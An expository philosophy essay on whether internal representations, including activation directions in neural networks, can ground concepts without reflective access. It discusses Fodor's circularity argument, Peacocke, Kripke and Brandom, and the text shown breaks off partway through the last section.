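# Whether Internal Representations Can Ground Concepts Without Reflective Access

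## What concepts, representations and reflective access are

A person can pick out the dogs from a few hundred photographs of animals quickly and almost without error, including dogs of breeds they have never seen before. If asked how they do it, they can't explain much. They may mention fur, four legs and a tail, but a fox has those too. Some internal state tracks which animals are dogs and guides the sorting, and the person cannot inspect it. What must a person have inside them to have the concept DOG, and is a state like that enough?

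Philosophers use "concept" to mean a part that different thoughts can share. The thought that dogs bark and the thought that Fido is a dog share the concept DOG, written in capitals to distinguish it from the word and the animal. A concept also has conditions under which it applies correctly. DOG applies to a poodle but not to a fox, whatever anyone thinks. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Concepts* (2005) lists categorization, inference, memory, learning and decision-making among the processes that depend on concepts.

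Philosophers disagree about what it takes to have a concept. Some hold that to have the concept DOG is to have an internal state that tracks dogs and feeds into thought and action, whether or not the thinker can notice that state. Others reply that a creature that sorts dogs with no awareness of what it is doing, or why, has a useful skill but lacks the concept. The answer matters for infants, animals and artificial neural networks, which sort many things but can say little or nothing reliable about how they do it. The question is hard to settle, partly because it is hard to test for a concept. One natural test is whether someone's sorting changes as it should when the evidence changes, but the philosopher Jerry Fodor argued that this test is circular, because treating something as evidence that an animal is a dog already requires the concept DOG.

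Fodor's account of having a concept is a useful minimum, and Byrne (2021) adopts it in *Concepts, Belief, and Perception*. On this account, a thinker has the concept DOG if and only if they can think about dogs as such, that is, as dogs. If the cages on the left hold dogs, a kennel hand who thinks "the animals on the left need water" may be thinking about dogs without thinking of them as dogs.

### Two uses of the word "concept"

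The philosopher Hannah Ginsborg separates two uses of "concept" that are easy to run together. One ties concepts to language and reasons. A thinker who has DOG in this sense can judge that something is a dog, can treat its bark as a reason for the judgement, and can take the judgement back when the reason fails. The other use is at home in psychology, where a concept is a mental representation, an item in the head that helps to explain how a creature sorts, learns and infers. Animals can share concepts of that kind with people. (Ginsborg's own theory of concept possession, which turns on a thinker's sense of responding appropriately, is a further matter.)

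John McDowell is a leading defender of the use of "concept" that ties concepts to reasons. Crary (2012), in *Dogs and Concepts*, describes the rationality involved as a capacity to step back from an impulse to believe or do something and ask whether one has a reason for it. Crary thinks critics are wrong to read McDowell as turning animals into mindless brutes, but that showing why requires a looser notion of a concept, one that fits some animals. On Crary's account, dogs think of things in some ways and not in others. For example, Crary's dog may believe that the two of them are walking on a street, but it does not believe that the street is named after an American president, even when the sign reads "JFK".

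The psychological use of "concept" has a wide and a narrow form. Researchers who study animals often use the wide form and ask only whether a response generalises across a whole category. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science uses the narrow form, reserving the word for representations that can recombine in deliberate thought. This excludes whatever lets English speakers hear a sharp boundary between the sounds /r/ and /l/, because a person can hear the difference without having a representation of /r/ that they could use in deliberate thought. So people who consider concepts mental representations need not count every internal sorting mechanism as a concept.

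The dispute over whether concepts are representations or reason-giving capacities is partly about explanation, so calling the representations "concept₁" and the capacities "concept₂" would not settle it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that the same move would dissolve disputes that nobody thinks are verbal. The argument over evolution, for example, would disappear if "human₁" meant humans with primate ancestors and "human₂" meant humans as creationists describe them. Michael Dummett, who held that concepts are abilities, thought that a representation in the head explains nothing, since one would still have to say what makes it a representation of dogs. Fodor thought that no serious science of the mind could do without such representations. Both were trying to explain how people think about dogs, and their explanations cannot both be right.

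Byrne thinks the question of what a concept is should be settled by a well-motivated stipulation, and remarks that the word "concept" gives theorists "endless possibilities" for talking past one another. On Byrne's preferred stipulation, even lizards and bees use concepts, because they perceive and all perception involves belief. Gualtiero Piccinini argues in *Two Kinds of Concept* that there are two kinds: implicit concepts, which resemble the prototypes that psychologists study, and explicit concepts, which carry the information that the language faculty needs. If Piccinini is right, the person with the photographs may have the concept DOG in one sense, whether or not they have it in the other. There would still be a substantive question about whether having an explicit concept consists partly in having an implicit one.

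### What makes an inner state a representation

Engineers who build neural networks often call any intermediate state of a network a "representation". Philosophers of cognitive science use the term more strictly. In *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, Harding sets out three criteria that many of them accept: the state carries information about some property, the system uses that information to do its task, and the state can misrepresent the property.

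Carrying information is a matter of statistics. Smoke carries information about fire because seeing smoke makes fire less of a surprise. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, states the idea with a standard formula, which for an internal state R and a property Z reads

I(R, Z) = H(Z) − H(Z | R).

H(Z) is the entropy of Z, the average surprise in finding out its value, and H(Z | R) is the average surprise that remains after learning R. If half the animals a person meets are dogs, whether the next one is a dog has an entropy of one bit. A state that switches on for every dog and for nothing else removes all the surprise, so it carries the full bit. A state that errs on one in ten dogs and one in ten non-dogs carries about 0.53 bits, and a state that switches on at random carries none.

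The formula does not distinguish correct representation from misrepresentation. A state that switches on for every animal except dogs also carries the full bit. *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a person wearing prism glasses that flip the image entering the eyes. The wearer reaches left for things on the right, and it is natural to say that their visual system misrepresents where things are, yet their internal states carry exactly as much information about the scene as anyone else's.

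Requiring that information be used narrows what counts as a representation. Yetman's example is a street map of Toronto. A walker who steers by the map uses its information about the streets, but someone who mops up spilled milk with it does not. The map also carries information about the ink that the printer had in stock, but it does not represent the ink, because nothing the walker does depends on that information. The format of the information matters too. The signal leaving the retina already contains the information that the animal in view is a dog, as Baker and colleagues note of objects in general, but the brain has to process the signal much further before that information is easy to read off.

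Misrepresentation is the hardest mark to explain. Harding imagines BERT, a language model from 2018, rejecting the grammatical sentence "John danced waltzes across the room" because it has misclassified "waltzes" as a verb. On this explanation, some state inside the model represented *verb* when the word was a noun, and later stages processed the word as a verb. An account of misrepresentation has to explain why that state is wrong, rather than a correct sign of something odder, such as "verb or plural dance". Information in Fred Dretske's sense cannot explain this, because a state carries the information that there is a fire only if there is one. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) points out that whatever carries information in this sense is never mistaken. Many philosophers appeal instead to what the state is for. Penn Today's *Defining neural representation* gives the example of neurons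 that fire when a mouse sees a predator and make it run, and that exist to help the mouse survive. If they fire at a harmless shadow, they are not doing what they are there to do, which can be called an error. For a trained network, Harding uses the task it learned to determine what its states are for.

Not everyone keeps all three marks. Harding offers them as building blocks for a theory, not as a strict definition. None of Yetman's four conditions mentions error. Yetman also objects to tying representation to success, because a walker who lines up a map's compass rose backwards will get lost every time but still has a map. That seems right about maps, but concepts require the possibility of error. A concept has conditions under which it applies correctly, so a state that could never be wrong about dogs is a poor candidate for the concept DOG.

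None of these conditions concerns whether the system can notice the state. Yetman makes this explicit and takes the standard cases of representation to be subconscious, such as cognitive maps, feature detectors, and the parse trees that the mind builds when a person hears a sentence. Anyone who accepts this account therefore accepts that there are non-reflective representations, which guide behaviour while the system lacks access to them. It remains an open question whether having one of them could amount to having a concept.

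### The person and the parts

One reason for doubt is that a representation can belong to a part of a thinker without belonging to the thinker. Drayson, in *The fragmented mind*, calls an attribution *personal* when it ascribes a mental state to the thinker as a whole, and *subpersonal* when it ascribes one to a system or structure inside the thinker. For example, a child reaching for the nearer of two toys sees that it is nearer, which is a fact about the child as a whole. A vision scientist would explain this by saying that the child's visual system represents retinal disparity, the small difference between the images in the two eyes, and computes depth from it. The child has never heard of retinal disparity and cannot think about it.

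The visual system's state passes all three tests because it carries information about disparity, the system uses it, and trick glasses could make it wrong. Yet hardly anyone would say the child has the concept RETINAL DISPARITY. So the fact that something inside a thinker represents X isn't enough to show that the thinker has the concept X. The dog sorter differs from the child in a way that may matter, because the sorter's inner state produces something the whole person can use. They see the animal *as a dog* and can go on to think about it, fear it or feed it. The parties disagree about how much of this use a concept requires and whether any of it must be reflective.

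Drayson presents the personal and subpersonal levels as two compatible ways of theorizing about one mind. Harding's three marks belong to the subpersonal level, so a network component could satisfy all three without settling what, if anything, the network as a whole thinks.

### Three grades of reflective access

"Awareness of one's own concepts" can mean several things, and arguments that demand it often do not say which.

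The most familiar is *reporting*. For Drayson, a mental state is explicit when the person can put its content into a sentence, given suitable prompting. Only a remark about the speaker's own state, such as "I'm taking that to be a dog", shows reflective access in the sense that matters here; "That's a dog" is about the animal. Our sorter can make the first kind of remark, but cannot report the state that does the sorting or what in the picture it responds to.

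*Monitoring* does not require language. A system monitors a representation when it tracks how well that representation is working and acts on the result. A sorter might, for example, detect that a verdict is shaky and check it again. A slow answer does not establish monitoring, because a photograph of a wolfish husky might produce a weak dog signal that slows the answer without anything in the sorter tracking the signal. The developmental psychologist Annette Karmiloff-Smith, in *Beyond modularity*, proposes that children's minds gradually turn information that is merely *in* the system into explicit knowledge available *to* the system, a process she calls representational redescription. Dennett (1993), in *Learning & Labeling*, agrees that psychology needs a model of a mind that re-represents what it has already represented. A child's information about retinal disparity, for example, is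 in the system but, as far as anyone can tell, never becomes knowledge available to it.

The most demanding grade is *grasping one's grounds as grounds*. A sorter at this level calls the animal a dog because of its muzzle and gait, takes those features to support that classification, and would reconsider on learning that foxes share them. This is close to the stepping back that Crary describes. This grade requires more than being open to criticism. Byrne points out that a believer who cannot justify anything, or cannot speak, can still be "answerable to criticism", because the belief can be defective and the believer can even be to blame for keeping it.

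A creature can have some grades of reflective access without others. A person who says "I think it's a dog, and I couldn't tell you why" reports a judgment without grasping its grounds. An animal without language might monitor its own judgments without reporting them. So an argument that having a concept requires some monitoring does not, by itself, support the claim that it requires a grasp of reasons.

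### Activations and directions

Neural networks make these questions concrete, because researchers can read and change every internal state of a network. A network turns an input into an output through a series of layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers, combines them using weights set during training, and passes on a new list. The list that a layer produces for a given input is its activation. A list of numbers is also a vector, which represents a point in a space with one dimension for each number.

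Real layers produce hundreds or thousands of numbers, but this example uses a layer that produces three, in a network that processes pictures of animals. A direction in the space of possible activations is also a list of three numbers, such as (0.6, 0.8, 0). To find how far an activation lies along that direction, one multiplies each number in the activation by the matching number in the direction and adds the results. For the poodle below, whose activation is (3, 4, 1), this gives 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 4 + 0 × 1 = 5.

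| Picture | Activation | Score along (0.6, 0.8, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Poodle | (3, 4, 1) | 5 |
| Husky | (5, 2.5, 2) | 5 |
| Cat | (4, −3, 2) | 0 |
| Horse | (−4, 3, 1) | 0 |

The direction separates the dogs from the other animals, although no single number does. The cat's first number and the horse's second number both fall between those of the two dogs, and each dog is paired with a non-dog on the third. Someone inspecting this layer one number at a time would conclude that it holds no clear information about dogs.

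Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, describe a similar shift in research on real networks. Early work on image classifiers suggested that individual units might encode properties such as *red* or *vertical edge*. Many researchers now suspect that networks encode properties as directions spread over many units, with the directions nearly at right angles to one another. A space can hold only as many directions at exact right angles as it has dimensions, but a space with thousands of dimensions can hold vastly more that are nearly at right angles, so a layer can encode more properties than it has numbers. This is called superposition. Williams and colleagues also warn that researchers use "feature" both for the direction and for the property it stands for. In the toy layer, the direction (0.6, 0.8, 0) is the vehicle, meaning what does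 the representing, and *being a dog* is the content, if the layer represents that at all.

Researchers can look for such directions by training probes, which are small classifiers, on a network's activations. A direction that sorts the pictures this cleanly carries information about dogs in a format that is easy to read, but later layers may still not use it. If they used only the third number, the network would respond to the poodle exactly as it responds to the horse.

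## Why sensitivity to evidence seems to presuppose the concept

Someone who has the concept DOG may hesitate over a grey, wolfish animal at the edge of a wood, but they should settle on "dog" once they notice its collar. Many philosophers hold that this sensitivity to evidence is part of having the concept, not just a test for it. Fodor, in *Having Concepts* (2004), calls this view "concept pragmatism" and finds it in nearly all the English-language philosophy of mind of the previous hundred years. Psychologists often assume it too, when they test whether a creature has a concept by checking whether it can tell things that fall under the concept from things that don't.

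Fodor thinks the view is circular. The arguments for this concern two capacities, sorting things and drawing inferences, but they have a common shape, which applies to evidence in general:

1. Having a concept C consists partly in being sensitive to evidence that something is C.
2. Being sensitive to that evidence means either treating it as bearing on whether the thing is C, or merely responding differently to Cs and to other things.
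3. A thinker who treats evidence as bearing on whether something is C already has C.
4. A thinker who merely responds differently to Cs may be using another concept, or none.
5. So sensitivity to evidence either presupposes having C or falls short of it, and cannot explain what having C consists in.

To take the collar as a sign that the animal is a dog, a person must be able to think that the animal is a dog, and DOG is part of that thought. This supports premise 3. The example of a kennel door that opens at the sound of barking supports premise 4, because the door responds differently to dogs but has no concepts. Someone who accepts the conclusion can still agree that everyone who has DOG is sensitive to evidence about dogs, but must reject the idea that this sensitivity explains why those people have the concept.

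Premise 1 can't require someone who has the concept DOG to be able to recognise every dog. Some dogs died long ago and left no trace, and there could be dogs so like cats that no human mind would ever tell them apart. Fodor remarks that only God would meet such a requirement. At most, premise 1 can require the ability to recognise good examples in good conditions. But someone can think about a kind of thing without having even this weaker ability. The best time to spot a blue thing is noon and the best time to spot a night-flier is night, so a person who is good at spotting both may be hopeless at spotting night-flying bluebirds (Fodor's invented example) and still have no trouble thinking about them.

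### Dogs, barkers and triangles

Suppose dogs bark and nothing else does. Someone who has the concept BARKER but not the concept DOG could then sort dogs from other animals perfectly by listening. Someone using DOG would sort the animals the same way, so we can't tell from the results which concept either person is using. Fodor thinks it matters how each would sort in cases that have not come up.

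| Case | Someone sorting by DOG | Someone sorting by BARKER |
|---|---|---|
| A poodle that barks | Includes it | Includes it |
| A cat that doesn't bark | Leaves it out | Leaves it out |
| A dog born without a voice | Includes it | Leaves it out |
| A parrot that has learned to bark | Leaves it out | Includes it |

The two people would respond differently to a voiceless dog or a barking parrot. The test works even if no such animals exist, because it concerns what each person would do on meeting one.

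This method fails for TRIANGLE and TRILATERAL. A triangle is a closed figure with three angles, and a trilateral is a closed figure with three straight sides. A closed figure with straight sides always has as many corners as sides, so every possible triangle is a trilateral and vice versa. The two sorters would therefore agree on any row added to the table. Yet it seems that a person could have one concept without the other. A child might have learned to look for three points without ever having thought about sides. Fodor's other examples include TWO and THE ONLY EVEN PRIME, which pick out the same number in every possible situation, but a toddler can count out two biscuits without knowing anything about primes.

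According to Fodor, sorting shows that someone has the concept TRIANGLE only if they sort according to TRIANGLE or a concept equivalent to it in meaning. But people can only sort according to concepts they have. The sorting condition for having TRIANGLE therefore includes having TRIANGLE or its equivalent, which Fodor calls "a very small circle".

The two sorters are sensitive to different evidence, even though their piles don't show it. If someone covers the corners of a figure with coins, only the person who counts sides can still sort it. But this difference doesn't reveal which concept each person has, because someone who has TRIANGLE and knows a little geometry may count sides to find out whether a figure has three angles.

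Fodor makes a similar point about pain. People judge whether others are in pain by how they behave, but someone who sorts people by whether they wince and groan may have only the concept of wincing and groaning. They would show that they have the concept PAIN if they took the wincing to be a symptom of pain. An account of PAIN needs this sort of sensitivity to evidence, but that sensitivity already involves PAIN.

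Fodor had used the triangle example ten years earlier, against behaviourists, who tried to explain concepts through dispositions to behave. According to Chrisley's *Individuating Concepts*, Fodor argued that sorting triangles and sorting trilaterals look the same from outside, and that only the inferences each sorter would draw could distinguish them. A strict behaviourist can't appeal to inferences, because they are mental. Chrisley replies that someone who explains concepts through behaviour need not reduce everything to behaviour, and could in any case look at what people say. Speech does help, since one sorter will say that the figures all have three corners and the other that they have three sides. But it helps only if the speaker means *corner* by "corner", and explaining that is about as hard as explaining what it is to have the concept.

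A theorist who isn't a behaviourist can accept that inferences distinguish TRIANGLE from TRILATERAL. A person with TRILATERAL immediately infers "this has three sides" from "this is a trilateral", while a person with TRIANGLE needs some geometry to infer it from "this is a triangle". On this view, having a concept is at least partly a matter of drawing the right inferences with it.

### Conjunction

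The approach looks strongest for logical concepts such as CONJUNCTION, the concept that English speakers express with "and". What "and" adds to a sentence is very simple, so a short list of inferences might capture all of it. The philosopher Christopher Peacocke gave such a list in the 1992 book *A Study of Concepts*, and Ludwig (1994), in *Blueprint for a Science of Mind*, sets out how it works. CONJUNCTION is the concept C such that, to have it, a thinker must find these three steps primitively compelling, and must do so "because they are of these forms":

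- from *p* and *q*, taken separately, to *p C q*
- from *p C q* to *p*
- from *p C q* to *q*

The letter C stands for whatever concept plays this role in someone's thinking. If a person who believes that it is raining and believes that it is cold infers the single thought "it is raining C it is cold", and is willing to infer either half from that thought, C works like "and".

A thinker finds a step *primitively compelling* when three things hold. They find it compelling, they do not find it so because they inferred it from another premise or principle, and having the concept does not require them to treat the step's correctness as answerable to anything else. A pupil who accepts the steps only because they follow from a rule in a logic textbook would fail the second requirement.

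Peacocke also has to explain why a concept that plays this part means *and*. On his account, C stands for whatever makes the three steps preserve truth for every *p* and *q*. The steps from *p C q* to *p* and to *q* always preserve truth only if *p C q* is false whenever *p* or *q* is false. The step to *p C q* always preserves truth only if *p C q* is true whenever both are true. Only the truth table for "and" meets both conditions.

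Peacocke adopted a rule to avoid circularity. An account of what it takes to have a concept must not mention that concept, as the concept it is, inside the thinker's own attitudes, unless the mention can be paraphrased away. For example, an account of having RED may say that the thinker tends to form a certain belief when a red thing is in view. Here "red" describes the thing, and the thinker may have no concept of red. The account cannot say that the thinker believes the thing to be red, because a thinker who believes that already has RED. The rule also blocks any appeal to thinkers who treat something as evidence that a thing is C, and Peacocke uses the placeholder C to obey it.

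Fodor thinks the words "because they are of these forms" make Peacocke's account circular again. They could mean that the form of the steps causes the thinker to find them compelling, or that the form is the thinker's reason for accepting them. Peacocke can't drop the words, because someone might accept all the right steps through a reflex or a rare disease, and that wouldn't give them the concept CONJUNCTION. But if "because" only names a cause, the account still seems to include these cases, since a form can trigger a reflex.

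Suppose instead that the form is the thinker's reason. Fodor sees only two things "form" could mean, logical form and syntactic form. The logical form of "John swims and Mary swims" is *p and q*. Since "and" is part of that form, nobody could accept an inference because of it without already having the concept CONJUNCTION. The syntactic form is just the arrangement of the symbols, and an arrangement doesn't make an inference valid. "John swims or Mary swims" has the same arrangement as "John swims and Mary swims", but only the sentence with "and" guarantees that John swims. On Fodor's view, English speakers accept the inference because they know that "and" expresses conjunction, and knowing that requires the concept.

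Ludwig had raised a milder version of this worry ten years before. To recognise the form of a step, a thinker must presumably recognise that one of the judgements has two parts joined by a connective, and that takes concepts of some kind, even if CONJUNCTION isn't among them. If Peacocke says that the thinker needn't recognise the form, it becomes unclear what finding the step compelling amounts to. (Kant and Kripke describe a related regress, in which following one rule seems to require a further rule for applying it.)

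Fodor's argument is weakest where it requires the most reflection from the thinker. Fodor holds that accepting the step from *p and q* to *p* shows a grasp of CONJUNCTION only if the thinker finds it compelling *that such steps are valid*. But a four-year-old who hears that Granny and Grandpa are coming, and runs to tell someone that Grandpa is coming, has probably never thought about validity, and most people would still credit the child with CONJUNCTION. If they are right, the child's acceptance of the step is more than a reflex but less than a judgement that the step is valid, and a defender of Peacocke needs to say what it is.

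### Where the replies break the argument

Peacocke rejects premise 2, which leaves a thinker only two options: judging that something is C, or merely responding. He holds that having a concept is being in a state that explains why the thinker makes certain transitions, not just having a set of dispositions. The victim of conjunctivitis therefore lacks CONJUNCTION despite making the same inferences as everyone else, because something different explains those inferences. Peacocke later suggested that for some concepts the explaining state is an "implicit conception", which the thinker may be unable to put into words. He also denies that the theory of concepts has to be complete before anyone can appeal to knowledge or reasons, since he thinks the theory of concepts and accounts of knowledge and reasons draw on distinctions from each other.

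Fodor's own account of the mind allows for a state of this kind. *Pragmatismo de conceptos y circularidad* (Erenfryd, 2021) summarises his view as the claim that thinking is computation over symbols in an inner language. A computation can respond to a symbol's shape without any access to its meaning. A mind might contain a symbol "&" and move from "*p* & *q*" to "*p*" whenever that shape appears. By the truth-table reasoning above, these moves would make "&" mean *and*, so the thinker wouldn't have to learn its meaning beforehand.

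An obvious objection is that Peacocke's condition is too weak. An AND gate in a pocket calculator outputs a 1 exactly when both of its inputs are 1, and nobody thinks it has CONJUNCTION. But the condition is about steps between a thinker's judgements, and the gate makes no judgements. The account therefore assumes a creature that can already think, much as Ludwig suspected, but it isn't circular in the way Fodor alleged, because it doesn't assume that the creature already has CONJUNCTION. So the reply seems to work for logical concepts, though it leaves thinking in general unexplained.

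Erenfryd defends a broader pragmatism than Peacocke's against premises 3 and 4. Erenfryd accepts premise 4 but considers it harmless, because sorting can be necessary for having a concept without being sufficient. The inferences a thinker draws from applying a concept can settle which concept it is, as the inferences about sides and angles did for TRIANGLE and TRILATERAL. Against premise 3, Erenfryd questions the word "already", using the example of a learner with no language who makes sounds in various situations while the speakers around them correct the mistakes. The learner understands nothing at first, but eventually uses the sounds as everyone else does and can produce one when asked to justify another. They have then acquired the concepts and the ability to recognise inferences at the same time. They didn't need to have a concept already in order to learn it, because they could follow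 the rules without representing them.

This story is a good answer to the claim that the concept must come earlier in time, but a weaker answer to the claim that it must come first in the order of explanation. If the learner grasps "dog" and "that barking is a reason to say 'dog'" in a single step, it remains unclear what that step consists in. Erenfryd describes what the learner can do afterwards, but according to premise 4, a creature might do all of that without understanding it. The training also depends on teachers who have the concepts, so the story applies awkwardly to animals, which nobody corrects in this way.

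The dilemma's conclusion requires that an account of having C be viciously circular. Verdejo (2013), in *The Rationalist Reply to Fodor's Analyticity and Circularity Challenge*, accepts that such an account may mention people who have C, but denies that this makes it viciously circular. An explanation is viciously circular only if it presupposes what it sets out to explain, and some circles are harmless. For example, economists define a country's gross domestic product as the value of everything it produces, but they can also calculate it as total spending or total income, and they explain each in terms of the others. According to Verdejo, an ordinary thinker has C by playing out in their own mental life the role that C has for a *rational* thinker who has it. Possession by a rational thinker is a narrower notion than possession in general, so the account explains the general notion in terms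 of a different one.

Verdejo spells out the rational role of a concept with a test that goes back to the logician Gottlob Frege. Two concepts C and D are different if a rational person could accept one thought while doubting another that differs only in containing D in place of C. Hesperus and Phosphorus, for example, are names for the same planet, the first for when it appears in the evening and the second for when it appears in the morning. A rational person can accept that a planet in the evening sky is Hesperus and doubt that it is Phosphorus, so HESPERUS and PHOSPHORUS are different concepts. The test also separates TRIANGLE from TRILATERAL, since a rational child can see that a figure has three angles before wondering how many sides it has.

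The Frege test is a good way to tell concepts apart, but it does less to explain what it is to have one. On Verdejo's account, the role of HESPERUS includes accepting the thought "that is Hesperus" when looking at the right part of the sky. Anyone who accepts that thought already has HESPERUS, so the account breaks Peacocke's rule because the concept appears inside the thinker's attitudes. Verdejo replies that Fodor can't reasonably insist on an explanation free of all such notions, and that the rational role could turn out to be the same role that a physical account of the mind describes in other terms. The two roles may be the same, but then the physical account would be what explains what it is for a creature to have HESPERUS.

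An example from the philosopher Tyler Burge raises a further difficulty for premise 3. A man believes that he has arthritis in his thigh and treats the ache there as evidence of it, although arthritis is a disease of the joints. Verdejo thinks that the man has the concept ARTHRITIS through his ties to other speakers who understand the word properly. Ludwig thinks that Peacocke, who accepts Burge's view, has to say that people can have beliefs involving concepts they don't possess. In that case the man takes something as evidence of arthritis without having ARTHRITIS, and premise 3 is false. Peacocke's rule would also no longer serve its purpose, because mentioning a concept inside someone's attitudes would no longer imply that they have it. But this is of limited use as a general escape from the dilemma, because the man borrows his concept from doctors, and somebody has to have it without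 borrowing it.

Fodor had long doubted that people learn concepts, and in a 2008 book he argued that nobody can learn even a concept built out of simpler ones, because the learning would be circular. Suppose a person learns a concept by testing the hypothesis that it applies to whatever is green or triangular. To test the hypothesis, they must think about things as green or triangular, so they already have the concept. Margolis and Laurence (2011), in *Learning Matters*, reply with the example of a dancer who misses the class on a Scottish country dance called Maxwell's Rant. The dancer watches from the side, builds up a description of the eight moves, watches again and corrects it. Finally the dancer realises that the "casting up" before the last turn is missing, and only then, with all of the evidence already in, puts together the concept of the whole sequence.

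The example shows that evidence can lead someone to a concept they don't yet have, if they can build it from concepts they already have. The dancer already had concepts of the individual moves. Fodor doubts that DOG has parts of this kind, and if he is right, the example doesn't explain how someone could acquire DOG. Margolis and Laurence themselves treat concepts without parts as a separate problem.

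### Thinking about dogs as such

Byrne adopts Fodor's alternative account, on which having DOG consists in nothing more than an ability to think of dogs as dogs. By the same formula, to have CONJUNCTION is to be able to think conjunctive thoughts. Neither definition includes an ability to sort or infer.

Almost everyone can agree that people who have DOG can normally think about dogs as dogs, but it is much less clear that this explains anything. The words "as dogs" put the concept inside the thinker's attitude, where Peacocke's rule forbids it, so Fodor's formula would fail the test he applies to Peacocke. McGinn, in *Fodor on Concept Possession*, argues that the formula isn't even correct. A person with brain damage may keep a concept but lose the ability to think with it, just as a paralysed person has legs but can't walk. Conversely, a person might be able to buy a procedure that installs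 a concept at the press of a button. In one sense they are already able to think about the thing, but they don't yet have the concept.

The example of the button relies on a loose sense of "able", and Fodor could reply that only the thoughts a person can have as they are now count. McGinn's argument about animals is harder to answer. Suppose that an animal has dogs in mind without having concepts. If that counts as thinking about dogs, thinking about dogs isn't enough for having DOG. If it doesn't count, "thinking" must mean thinking with concepts, and the formula amounts to the claim that to have a concept is to be able to think with it. McGinn concludes that a concept is a mental representation, and that, in the case of DOG, the representation normally makes it possible to think about dogs.

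In *Putting Concepts to Work*, Prinz and Clark object that Fodor treats thinking as prior to action. His theory allows for a thinker who never acts, and they reply that evolved creatures are not like that, because brains exist to guide action. Fodor could accept this claim about brains and still deny that guiding action is part of having a concept. But their point does weaken the idea that one can describe thinking about dogs first and add its effects on behaviour later.

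Besides the formula, Fodor has a theory of what makes a thought be about dogs. In Erenfryd's summary, a thinker has DOG when they have an inner symbol that stands in the right lawlike relations to dogs in the world. This explains what having DOG is without mentioning DOG inside the thinker's attitudes. But triangles are a problem here too, because any law that connects a symbol with triangles also connects it with trilaterals. *Dispositions Indisposed* argues more generally that the situations in which a symbol would occur don't fix what it means unless one also considers what else the thinker has in mind at the time. Taking those other thoughts into account would mean giving up Fodor's claim that each concept gets its content independently of the others. Fodor can still separate TRIANGLE from TRILATERAL by saying that they are inner symbols that differ in form but stand for the same figures.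 The two sorters would then differ in which symbol operates inside them.

In a footnote to his discussion of dogs and barkers, Fodor suggests that what a person "has in mind" when they sort involves a representation of the criterion that plays "the right kind" of causal role in the sorting. Two people whose piles match could then have different concepts because different representations produce the piles. The suggestion doesn't require either person to notice, report or assess the representation, so it could help anyone who thinks that a non-reflective representation can ground a concept. It also avoids the two options in premise 2, since a representation of dogs could guide the sorting without the person first judging that the evidence bears on whether something is a dog.

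This way out of the circle could fail for two reasons. First, the circle returns if a state inside someone can represent dogs only when that person already has the concept DOG. Second, the right kind of causal role can't be just any role in guiding behavior. When a child reaches for the nearer toy, her visual system uses a representation of retinal disparity to guide the reach, but she doesn't have the concept RETINAL DISPARITY. Fodor doesn't say what further role the representation would have to play for her to have it.

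## The case for requiring awareness of one's own concept use

Many philosophers since Immanuel Kant have held that having a concept takes more than a representation that guides behaviour. They think the thinker must also be aware, in some way, of what they are doing when they sort things or draw inferences. Some require a lot, such as knowing one's reasons, while Hannah Ginsborg requires only a sense that one's response fits.

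### Four arguments that sorting is not enough

In a 1762 essay on logic, Kant wrote that a dog can tell a roast from a loaf of bread, but only in the sense that the two affect it differently and set off different behaviour. The dog doesn't judge that the roast is not a loaf. In a letter of 1789 to Marcus Herz, Kant imagined being an animal of this kind. His representations would follow one another in an orderly way, by laws of association, and could even move his feelings and desires, but he would not be aware of them and would know nothing through them. As an argument about dogs, this becomes:

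1. Association alone can make a creature respond differently to dogs and to other things, without the creature being aware of its representations.
2. To use the concept DOG is to judge that something is a dog.
3. Nobody can judge that something is a dog without being aware of the representations that they bring together in the judgement.
4. So a creature can respond differently to dogs without using DOG.

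The claim about judgement is doubtful if it means that people must attend to their own representations. A driver who sees a dog run into the road is thinking about the dog. But Kant's considered view in the *Critique of Pure Reason* is that "I think" must be *able* to accompany a person's representations, so the driver only needs to be capable of the thought "I think that's a dog".

Saul Kripke's 1982 book on Wittgenstein contains an argument about meaning that applies equally to concepts. Suppose a woman has only ever added numbers smaller than 57, and someone asks her for 68 + 57. She answers 125. A sceptic suggests that by "plus" she has always meant "quus", where

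x quus y = x + y, if x and y are both less than 57;
x quus y = 5, otherwise.

All her past answers fit both addition and quus, and if she meant quus, she should now say 5. Kripke looks for a fact about her that would make it true that she meant addition. He requires this fact to justify her answer as well, because otherwise she would only be guessing when she says "125".

Her disposition to give sums is an obvious candidate. But some numbers are too long for her to add in a lifetime, and she is also disposed to make mistakes, such as forgetting to carry and answering 115. Kripke's main complaint would stand even if she were immortal and never slipped:

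1. Whatever makes it true that she meant addition must show that she *should* answer 125.
2. Her dispositions show only that she *will* answer 125.
3. So meaning addition isn't just having a disposition to give sums.

Kripke's sceptic goes on to rule out every other candidate and concludes that there is no fact about what she meant.

Anandi Hattiangadi rejects the first premise. Thornton (2021), in *Bootstrapping conceptual normativity?*, sets out the objection that a rule stating that "dog" applies correctly to something if and only if it is a dog divides correct uses from incorrect ones but doesn't prescribe what anyone should do. Ginsborg (2011), in *Primitive Normativity and Skepticism About Rules*, replies that this "should" is a thin one that concerns how to use the word correctly, and that someone may have good reason to use a word incorrectly. A disposition doesn't provide even this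 thin "should". Salt is disposed to dissolve in water, but a pinch that stays solid because the water is saturated hasn't made a mistake.

Kripke doesn't mention awareness in his argument, and the argument leads to a demand for awareness only if the woman must be able to appreciate the fact that justifies her answer. Wilfrid Sellars made that sort of demand explicit in the 1956 essay *Empiricism and the Philosophy of Mind*. He held that to describe someone as knowing something is to place them in "the logical space of reasons", where people justify what they say. For a person's remark "This is green" to express knowledge, it must reliably indicate that something green is present, and the person must know that it does.

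Robert Brandom turned Sellars's view into a theory of concepts. Brandom's standard example is a parrot that squawks "That's red" whenever it sees something red. The parrot doesn't treat this as following from "That's scarlet" or as ruling out "That's green". Brandom's reasoning is roughly:

1. What makes a concept the concept RED is its place among reasons: what counts in favour of applying it, what follows from applying it and what it excludes.
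2. To grasp that place, a creature must treat some claims as reasons for or against others.
3. The parrot doesn't treat anything as a reason.
4. So the parrot lacks RED, however reliable its squawks are.

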